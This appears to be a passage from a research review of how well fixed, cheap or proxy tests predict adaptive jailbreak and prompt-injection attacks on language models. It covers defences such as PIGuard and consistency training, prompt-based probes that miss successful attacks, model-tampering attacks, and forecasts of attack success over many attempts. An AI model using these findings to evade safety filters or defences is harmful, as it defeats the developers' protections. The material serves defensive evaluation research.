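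How well fixed attacks predict the defences' ranking under adaptive attacks depends on the model and on how one summarises the attacks. If each defence is scored by its worst-case attack success rate (ASR), the rank correlation between fixed and adaptive results over the seven defences is about 0.7 on Qwen3-4B and −0.45 on Llama-3.1-8B. With so few defences, both 95% intervals include zero. If each defence is scored by its average ASR over the attacks instead, the correlations are about 0.1 and −0.1, and PIGuard ranks best under fixed attacks but worst under adaptive ones on both models.

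PIGuard also did badly in *AutoDojo*, which tested ten defences on five models. The attacks were rewritten by a language model that learned only whether earlier injections had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. A classifier trained on known injections can learn their wording, which an attacker can change while keeping the same instruction.

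Five of the ten defences kept the fixed attacks' success rate close to zero on GPT-4o-mini, so the fixed benchmark could barely rank them. The adaptive attack had some success against all of them except Progent, which checks each action against rules outside the model. The attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the material being read determine the action, a weakness that a benchmark made up of precise instructions would miss.

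Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately on Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the ASR of the fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. Rules about actions may well be harder to get around than a classifier. But the adaptive attack was a single hand-written template tried on one small model, and similarly weak tests misled the designers of image defences.

### The same defences under fixed and adaptive attack

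Two papers from May 2026 report fixed and adaptive results for the same models before and after safety training, which allows a closer comparison. They are Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, and Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. The two teams overlap and use almost the same attacker.

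Both papers study consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. One method, BCT, trains the model to answer the disguised request with its own earlier response to the plain one. Another, ACT, trains the model's internal activations on the disguised request to match those on the plain one. A third, OPCT, has the model answer the disguised request and corrects that answer by comparing it with what the original model would do on the plain one.

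For jailbreaks, the fixed test used one prepared attack per request. The adaptive attacker was a small language model that the researchers trained separately against each defended model. It had 40 attempts per request, in eight sessions of five, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. All the ASRs are therefore the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Study | Model | No defence, fixed → adaptive | BCT | ACT or OPCT |
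|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 1% | ACT: 4.5% → 1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 18.4% → 30% | ACT: 0.0% → 0% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 51.0% → 36% | ACT: 2.4% → 14% |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 14.3% → 57% | ACT: 11.2% → 33% |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 0.0% → 15.3% | ACT: 1.0% → 0% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 31.6% → 95% | 0.0% → 16.9% | OPCT: 0.0% → 0.0% |
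| | Qwen3-8B | 37.8% → 100% | 4.1% → 12.0% | OPCT: 0.0% → 1.2% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 0.0% | OPCT: 1.1% → 0.0% |

Han and colleagues report adaptive rates of about 12% and 4% for BCT on the two Qwen models in their text, but higher rates in their table. The two papers also report different rates for BCT on Qwen3-8B, partly because Han and colleagues required a higher score to count an answer as harmful.

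Without a defence, the fixed test was a poor guide to how often adaptive attacks succeeded. In Shah and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-20B had a fixed attack success rate of 12.2%, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of requests. The study's ten defended models ranked in a similar order on both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. The 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9 if the ten models were independent, but they come from only five base models.

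Han and colleagues' fixed test was less useful for ranking, because four of their six defended models scored exactly zero. Under adaptive attack, those four had ASRs between 0% and 16.9%. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B with BCT, resisted every fixed and adaptive attack, but BCT also reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 90.6% to 6.8%.

Shah and colleagues ran the same comparison for prompt injection, with ACT and BCT trained on injections instead. The fixed ASR averages results over four attack types, and the adaptive ASR is the share of examples on which at least one of eight attempts worked.

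| Model | No defence, fixed → adaptive | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 100% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 0.2% → 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 96.3% | 2.5% → 94.4% | 0.7% → 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 90.9% | 17.8% → 42.6% | 34.2% → 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 100% | 27.6% → 57.4% | 39.3% → 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% → 100% | 3.1% → 98.1% | 2.0% → 96.3% |

Here the fixed and adaptive rankings of the ten defended models were closer to reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.56 (95% interval about −0.88 to 0.10). The two Gemma versions had fixed ASRs of 2.0% and 3.1%, yet the adaptive attacker succeeded almost every time. The larger number of attempts doesn't explain this, because eight independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once only 15% of the time.

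The fixed test was more useful for choosing between BCT and ACT for a given base model. The same method did better on both the fixed test and the adaptive attack for four of the five bases, although the adaptive difference on Gemma was negligible. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better on the fixed test and ACT did better under the adaptive attack. For jailbreaks, the two tests agreed on three bases and disagreed on Phi-4-reasoning, where the fixed scores were only one point apart. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT and ACT did equally well under the adaptive jailbreak attack.

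The fixed and adaptive tests probably agreed better on jailbreaks because the attacks were more alike. The adaptive attacker started from examples in the same style as the fixed jailbreaks, which was also the style the researchers had used in training. For prompt injection, the attacker started from a separate set of hand-written examples. A high correlation on jailbreaks may therefore show mainly that the two tests used similar attacks.

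### The level of risk

A model with a fixed attack success rate (ASR) near zero can still have a high adaptive ASR. In the consistency-training studies, twelve defended models had fixed jailbreak ASRs below 5%, and their adaptive ASRs ranged from 0% to 17%. Six defended models had fixed prompt-injection ASRs below 5%, and their adaptive ASRs ranged from 59% to 98%. No single correction factor could convert fixed ASRs into adaptive ASRs.

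A high fixed score is more informative than a low one, because it comes from attacks that worked and that anyone can reuse. The risk is therefore at least that high for the requests tested. An adaptive attack can also miss weaknesses that a fixed one finds. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51% of requests and the trained attacker on 36%, despite its 40 attempts. The fixed templates in *When Skills Meet Safety* also found far more failures in Gemma-2-9B than GCG did. An evaluator who can run both kinds of attack should count a request as broken if either succeeds.

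The adaptive ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues cite ASRs for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive prompt injection of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The real ASR grew more slowly, presumably because some cases were much harder than others, so even a good estimate for one attempt doesn't give the ASR for a persistent attacker. A developer who needs to know whether the ASR is below some limit has to run the adaptive attack with the number of attempts it is worried about.

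### The order of models and defences

Fixed tests do better at ranking, but only when their attacks still succeed reasonably often. The *AI Security Leaderboard* also notes that static attacks tend to plateau on the most robust targets, the ones a careful buyer is most likely to compare.

Fixed tests are also more trustworthy when the candidates use similar defences. BCT and ACT are related training methods, and fixed attacks usually identified the better one on a given base model. Similarly, He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B on examples of attacks and another to reason about the user's task as well. The average ASR of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6% with the first method and 4.2% with the second. The ASR of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0% and 27.5% respectively, so both tests ranked the original model and the two trained versions in the same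 order.

A fixed benchmark's ranking of defences is least reliable when one defence may have learned to recognise the benchmark's attacks and another has not. PIGuard is the clearest example, but training can have the same effect. BCT reduced Qwen3-8B's prompt-injection ASR by 62 points on fixed attacks and by two points on adaptive ones. A developer choosing among different kinds of defence can use a fixed benchmark to discard those that fail it, then run adaptive attacks on the rest.

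## Can a score computed from the prompt tell which attacks will succeed?

A judge can't score a request until the model has answered it. Some scores that take less computation need only the prompt, so a company can use them to block a request before the model writes anything. The simplest ones classify the text. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the prompt. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Google has added probes to its production Gemini systems, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Other internal scores need no training. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) looks for signs of a jailbreak in the uncertainty of the middle layers' next-word predictions at each point in the prompt.

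If such a score could also tell which attacks will succeed, evaluators could use it as a proxy for running the attacks.

### How researchers usually validate these scores

Researchers usually collect harmful and harmless prompts and measure how well the score separates them, often with AUROC. This test is easy to pass when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data.

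David and Fomin (2026) used a stricter test in *Prompted to Discriminate*, scoring each dataset with a probe trained only on the others. Across 13 datasets and three open-weight models, adding a short instruction to classify the prompt raised the average AUROC by up to about 0.04. On two of the models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

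A score can also do well by detecting that a prompt is encoded, not that it is harmful. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) put harmful prompts into simple codes and left the harmless ones in plain English. Their score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A statistic that measured only the mix of characters did even better, at 0.997 or more. When the team encoded the harmless prompts too, their score's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

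### Harmful intent and actual success

Passing all these tests shows only that a score detects harmful intent, which is a property of the prompt. An attack's success also depends on the model that receives it. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score that detects intent well also predicts success.

Their main score uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input. They insert three learned vectors before the user's message and measure how much weight the model gives them when it reaches the end of the prompt. Because the vectors stay in a fixed place, disguising a prompt can't change where they measure. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts then turns the measurements into a score from 0 to 1. On new prompts from the same dataset, its AUROC for harmful intent was 0.985.

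The main experiment used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, each once plain and once wrapped in one of five fixed templates, such as a role-play. The benign requests got the same templates so that the score could not do well just by detecting a template. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the prompts without the inserted vectors, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers.

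| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that obtained a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for harmful intent (harmful against benign requests) | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for success (successful against failed attacks) | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the harmful requests look safer, even though it made them more dangerous. Luo and colleagues' reported effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03.

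Of the 100 wrapped attacks, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. In about 78% of the 1,971 possible pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the failed attack looked more harmful.

### Why the ranking reverses

A score can separate attacks from harmless prompts perfectly and still rank failed attacks above successful ones. Suppose a blunt demand for the secret of a card trick scores 0.9, and the model refuses. The same demand hidden in a story about a magician's apprentice scores 0.4, and the model reveals the secret. A harmless question about the history of playing cards scores 0.1. Both attacks score above the harmless question, so the AUROC for detecting intent is 1. Between the two attacks, the successful one scores lower, so the AUROC for predicting success is 0.

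One likely reason is that a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. A disguise that prevents the model from recognising the harm may also prevent a score computed from the model's internal activity from detecting it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that successful jailbreaks weakened the internal signal of harmfulness in most of the four models tested. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the most successful, so something else must matter too. *HARC* (2026) found that the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal separate in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that a model could detect harm without refusing. Luo and colleagues similarly hypothesise that wrapping weakens the signal their score measures and separately changes whatever makes the model comply.

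The requests themselves may explain part of the reversal. The reversal also appeared in the plain requests, though only five of those succeeded. Some requests labelled harmful are milder than others, and a mild request could easily get both a low score and an answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks with higher scores still succeeded less often after Luo and colleagues accounted for each request's plain score, plain outcome and template.

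The templates also account for part of the reversal. Two of the five produced 21 of the 27 successes, so most of the 1,971 pairs compare attacks that used different templates. If the most effective templates also lower the score, the ranking will reverse even if the score doesn't predict which requests succeed within a template. When the team adjusted for this, the AUROC rose to 0.333 (95% interval 0.236 to 0.444), so the reversal is weaker within templates but still present.

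### What a filter would block

A company could block every prompt that scores above a threshold. Luo and colleagues used benign prompts to set two thresholds, one that should block 5% of harmless traffic and another that should block 10%, and then applied both to the 100 wrapped attacks.

| | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts actually blocked | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failed attacks blocked | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 59 of 73 (80.8%) |
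| Successful attacks blocked | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |
| Successful attacks that random blocking would stop | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Successes among attacks let through | 23 of 65 (35%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |

The filter mostly blocks attacks that the model would have refused anyway. At the 5% threshold, it still stops four successful attacks, about 2.6 times as many as blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would. The success rate among the remaining attacks rises from 27% to 35% only because the filter removes so many failed attacks.

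A developer may overestimate the filter's benefit. The filter blocks 35 of the 100 attacks but reduces successes only from 27 to 23. If it blocked 35% of the successful attacks too, about 18 would remain. The reversed ranking accounts for the five extra successes, and the rest get through because the filter misses many harmful prompts of every kind.

### Training the score on outcomes

Luo and colleagues then trained a classifier on the same internal measurements to predict success instead of intent. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.930 on wrapped attacks whose requests it had not seen in training. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about whether an attack will succeed before the model starts its response. If this classifier had blocked the same number of attacks as the 5% filter, about four successful attacks would have got through instead of 23. That comparison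 doesn't hold the number of blocked benign prompts equal, so it may overstate the new classifier's advantage.

The score did worse on less familiar attacks. Its AUROC was 0.875 on a template left out of training. When the team repeated the training and testing on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset with more varied disguises, the AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

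Performance can fall much further when the method of attack changes. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes on the outcomes of 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods on five open-weight models. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The team then took the ten most successful attacks and held out each in turn. Accuracy on the held-out attack was often worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model that had no safety training. Luo and colleagues' score held up better, probably because their templates resemble each other more than these attacks do.

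Developers also still have to run attacks and judge the answers to get training data for an outcome-trained score, and the results from one model may not apply to another. Luo and colleagues gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models five tries at each request, and on 81% of requests the attack succeeded against only one or two of the three. Chance alone would have produced such a split on about 29% of requests.

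### Other models, attacks and judges

The AUROC of 0.220 is based on only 27 successes, but its 95% interval, 0.109 to 0.343, is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The result was also stable when the team sampled five random answers per prompt. Four other internal signals, including one that required no insertion into the prompt, had AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248. Llama Guard, used to classify the prompt's text, had an AUROC of 0.507 in the main experiment. It predicted success about as well as guessing, but it did not tend to rank successful attacks below failed ones, as the internal signals did. On WildJailbreak, Llama Guard reached 0.625, while the team's intent score had 0.359.

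Results from the other target models give mixed support. A score computed from Qwen2.5-7B's own activity had an AUROC of 0.078 for attack success, but only ten attacks succeeded against that model. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.470, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Mistral-7B answered 68% of the plain harmful requests and 70% of the wrapped ones, so wrapping gave the attacker almost no advantage for a score to predict.

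A second judge, Qwen3-14B, found only 14 successes in the main experiment, all among the 27 that Llama Guard had found. Under Qwen3-14B's labels, the intent score's AUROC for success stayed at 0.220, and the outcome-trained score's fell from 0.930 to 0.883. There were too few successes for the team to tell whether the outcome-trained score reflected anything beyond which templates work.

The judges disagreed more about seven published attacks on the Llama model: GCG, Best-of-N, four other automated searches, and Many-shot, which fills a long prompt with examples.

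| Attack | Success rate: Llama Guard, Qwen3 | Intent score's AUROC for success: Llama Guard, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17%, 9% | 0.19, 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 34%, 20% | 0.20, 0.24 |
| TAP | 16%, 6% | 0.31, 0.21 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38%, 14% | 0.28, 0.51 |
| Best-of-N | 94%, 26% | 0.35, 0.54 |
| PAIR | 52%, 7% | 0.48, 0.43 |
| Many-shot | 18%, 18% | 0.48, 0.49 |

The reversal is clear under both judges only for GCG and AutoDAN. Of the 14 AUROCs, six have intervals entirely below 0.5 and none has one entirely above. Because the attacks share a pool of 200 requests, Luo and colleagues estimate that these results and nine from the comparison of target models are together equivalent to only about 2.5 independent results. No person checked the judges' labels. The evidence is strong that the intent score doesn't identify successful attacks, but whether it ranks them backwards depends on the model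 and the attack.

### CLEVER, an earlier score without attacks

Researchers studying image classifiers had already argued over a score meant to measure robustness without attacks. A successful attack shows that changing an image by a certain amount can fool the classifier, but a smaller change might also work. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, which estimates a size below which no change can fool the classifier.

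Suppose a classifier gives an image 5 points for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the lead of 2 can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change to the image. No change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can then turn the cat into a dog. In general,

smallest change that works ≥ lead / steepest slope.

The lead is easy to compute, but the steepest slope anywhere near the image is hard to find. CLEVER measures the slope at random nearby points, in 500 batches of 1,024, and keeps the steepest from each batch. It then estimates the true maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values.

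Weng and colleagues validated CLEVER against real attacks on 11 networks. For eight small networks, the reported average CLEVER score and average change that an attack needed have a rank correlation of about 0.90. Much of this correlation comes from pooling two datasets, because classifiers of handwritten digits took larger changes to fool than classifiers of small photographs. The correlation is 0.4 among the four digit networks and 0.8 among the four photograph networks. For a larger network, Inception-v3, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the class the attacker aimed for. The score was certainly too high for those images, though Weng and colleagues report that the excess was fairly small.

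Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined a vulnerable classifier with an extra step that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a fixed set of levels, so that its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between levels. Almost all of CLEVER's random points would land on the flat parts, so it would find no slope and rate the classifier as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory excludes sudden jumps, but very steep ramps would satisfy the theory and cause the same problem. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also hide slopes by accident, and CLEVER does not detect this. Attacks that follow slopes fail for the same reason, so Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER had not solved the problem it was meant to solve.

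In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes an image and can therefore calculate the slope as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. They tested this on a large network, using either coarser colours or JPEG compression as the step. For a randomly chosen wrong class, the average score was 0.356 with neither, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with compression, so neither step made the network look more robust.

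This answers the rounding example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work for a user who knows what is hiding the slopes and can remove it. A user who doesn't know would still get a high score without any warning. CLEVER therefore has to be adapted to each defence, much as an attack does.

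## Can a small or artificial attack predict a larger one?

CLEVER was an attempt to measure robustness without an attack. An evaluator can instead run an attack that takes less work than the one of interest and use its result as a proxy. The easier attack may involve tampering with the model in ways ordinary users can't, far fewer attempts, or a weaker attacker.

### Tampering with the model

Users of a hosted model can only send it text. Its developer can also change its weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Two of the proxies that Beyer and colleagues tested, prefilling and the embedding-space attack, already gave the tester more control than most users have.

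A tampering test can serve as a predictor or as a cautious upper estimate. A good predictor gives high scores to models that prompt attacks break easily and low scores to the rest. An upper estimate only has to exceed what prompt attacks achieve. Suppose tampering always recovered 60 points of lost knowledge, while prompt attacks recovered anywhere from 0 to 50. Tampering would then be a safe upper estimate, but it would not predict which models are more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

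*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tries both uses on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sixty-four are checkpoints, eight from each of eight training methods meant to suppress the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, and the other is a public model. A multiple-choice test measured that knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on the test, and the original model scored 70%. An attack's success was the number of points it added to a suppressed model's score.

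Five of the 11 attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, one trained it further on harmless text, and two trained it further on biology papers. The tampering attacks took little computation. No fine-tuning attack took more than 50 training steps, while GCG, one of the prompt attacks, ran the model 5,120 to 25,600 times.

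Each model has 11 results, and three weighted combinations of them (principal components) account for 89% of the variation across models. A model's weakness to one attack therefore helps predict its weakness to others. This is partly expected, because the results of the five prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, and attacks that measure almost the same thing can be summarized by a few components.

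#### As an upper estimate

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks added at least as many points as the best prompt attack. The estimate was also very loose. For each method, the table shows the checkpoint that best suppressed biology knowledge while keeping general ability intact.

| Suppression method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
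| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Prompt attacks added between 1 and 14 points, and tampering added between 8 and 47. The rank correlation between the two gains is about 0.3, and with only eight models the true correlation could easily be zero. Circuit breaking looks worse than RMU under the best tampering attack, although prompt attacks gained four times as much against RMU as against circuit breaking.

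A loose upper estimate is still useful when it is low, because if fine-tuning can't bring the knowledge back, prompts probably can't either. Only TAR came close to preventing that recovery here, and it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently. For an open-weight model, real attackers can tamper with the weights in the same way, so the tampering result is a direct measurement rather than a proxy.

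#### As a predictor

Gentler kinds of tampering were better predictors. The results of deleting weights, training on harmless text and disturbing the activations all correlated with those of the best prompt attack.

An evaluator would usually have some prompt attacks already, so Che and colleagues measured what tampering attacks add to them. They predicted each model's worst prompt-attack result from sets of other attacks, testing each prediction on a suppression method left out of the fitting. With four attacks per set, allowing tampering attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, which means the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. This may overstate the gain because they compared the best set of each kind, and with hundreds of possible sets that include tampering attacks but only a handful that don't, the best tampering set was more likely to score well by chance.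 Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt-attack result.

A stricter check used a attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, though deleting weights and training on harmless text still had some predictive value. Tampering results poorly predicted the models' performance on a different biology test from the institute, so a result for one set of questions may not carry over to another.

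The results for jailbreaks were less clear. The team repeated the experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning outperformed the best of five prompt attacks on every model except the compliant one, but there was no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. With only nine models, a true correlation of 0.6 could easily be missed. Tampering did correlate with Cascade, a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, but generally did not outperform it. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate for the five weaker prompt attacks but not for Cascade, the strongest attack and the one a developer would most want to cover.

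All of these models came from one eight-billion-parameter base, so the 65 are worth far fewer independent ones.

### From a few attempts to many

An evaluator may be able to afford 100 attempts per request while worrying about an attacker who makes 10,000. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

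1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The attack success rate (ASR) per request is the average of this quantity over all requests, each with its own *p*. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives a different and often badly wrong answer. For example, two sets of 100 requests can both have an ASR of 5% on the first attempt. In the equal set, every request has a *p* of 5%. In the unequal set, 10 requests have a *p* of 45%, 50 have 1%, and 40 have 0.01%.

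| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal requests | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal requests | 5% | 15% | 42% | 64% | 85% |

The easy requests in the unequal set fall almost at once, and from then on the ASR depends on how many hard ones remain.

Estimating *p* separately for each request doesn't solve the problem. After 100 attempts on the unequal set, about 58 requests would have no successes. An evaluator who assumed *p* was zero for those requests would predict an ASR of 42% at any larger budget, which is half the true value at 10,000 attempts. The evaluator has to estimate how *p* varies across all requests, including those with no successes yet.

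#### Power-law forecasts

The first forecasts skipped that step and fitted a curve to the ASR. In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that −log(ASR) falls roughly as a power law, *aN*⁻ᵇ, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. Power laws fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the ASR at up to about 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6%.

This was puzzling, because the formula for a single request implies that the chance of the model resisting every attempt falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained that each request does follow the exponential curve, but the average over all requests follows a power law if enough of them have a very small *p*. The exponent *b* depends on how the requests are distributed near *p* = 0. The paper also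 explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception that had failed faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded against it within the budget, so it had no tail of very hard requests.

Fitting a straight line to such a curve on logarithmic axes also has statistical problems. According to Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, the points on the curve are not independent, because they come from the same attempts, and some are more precise than others. The curve may also not have reached its long-run shape within the measured range. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each request, and make more attempts on the hardest requests, which largely determine the ASR at high budgets.

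Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the same distribution to jailbreaks. For large budgets, their forecast from *n* attempts to *N* attempts is

ASR at *N* = 1 − (1 − ASR at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵇ,

where *b* comes from the fitted distribution. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and *b* is 0.3, the forecast is 80% for 1,000 attempts and 90% for 10,000.

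They tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that estimates each request's *p* separately. Their forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to six points, which makes a model look safer than it is.

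The most successful attack again depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

#### Where the power law fails

A tenfold extrapolation is fairly short. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) tested a hundredfold one. Biroli attacked two small Qwen models with 400 requests, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of each request. Several forecasts were fitted to the first 100 attempts and compared with a separate run of 10,000 attempts.

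On the seven-billion-parameter model, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts would leave about 74% of the unbroken requests still unbroken at the lower exponent, but 22% at the higher one. A power law fitted to the early attempts therefore overstates how well the model resists repeated attempts.

Biroli measured errors in the share of requests still unbroken, across two models and three ways of judging the answers. The fixed power law was typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 20, and Feng and colleagues' method by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. His own model, in which the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve across requests, was wrong by a factor of at most about 1.2. If 4% of requests remain unbroken and the forecast was 8%, the actual ASR is 96% and the forecast ASR was 92%, a difference that would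 rarely change a choice between models. But a developer who wants to know how many requests will stay safe would overestimate the number by a factor of two.

Two other problems grow with the number of attempts. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the curve depends on the hardest one, and measuring beyond that point requires more requests. The judge's false flags also add up, as they could in the test by Beyer and colleagues. A blind check by hand found that only 14% of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, this judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers, which gives a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts.

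The beta distribution can also fail. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests broke on nearly every attempt, while many others broke rarely or never in 100 attempts. No single beta distribution fitted both groups, and a version that treated a share of requests as unbreakable did not fit well either.

These forecasts can replace a long run of random attempts, but none of them covers an attacker who learns from refusals. The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next, and Biroli and Kazdan et al. both exclude attacks that adapt to earlier results.

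#### More prompts instead of more attempts

A developer that got no unwanted answers from a thousand test prompts may also want to know whether any of a million different prompts would produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability, however small, that each tested prompt produces the unwanted answer. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a larger set of prompts.

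The method relies on a regularity in extreme values. If the success probability of the best prompt is written as 10⁻ᵏ, *k* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (*k* = 6) and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (*k* = 4). Then *k* would be about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the best of 100,000 prompts would work about once in 60 tries.

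The team tested this on Claude models with prompts asking about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. A developer can use a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten as a warning that a rare failure is likely to appear after release, but not as proof that it won't.

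Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which is easier than determining whether any harmful answer appears. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. The method does not account for how real attackers change their prompts once they see what works.

### From a weaker attacker to a stronger one

Many adaptive attacks use a language model as the attacker, so their results depend on how capable that model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. It tested 22 open models as attackers against 29 targets, after removing the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse to attack. Each pair ran up to four published attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per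 request. Each pair's result was the ASR per request of its most successful attack.

The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between an attacker's score and its average ASR. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and the ASR fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the best attacker's.

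For each target, the team related the ASR to the capability gap. They converted each test score *s* to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), so that a gap near the top of the scale counts for more, and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. With the ASR converted in the same way, the median relationship was

ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

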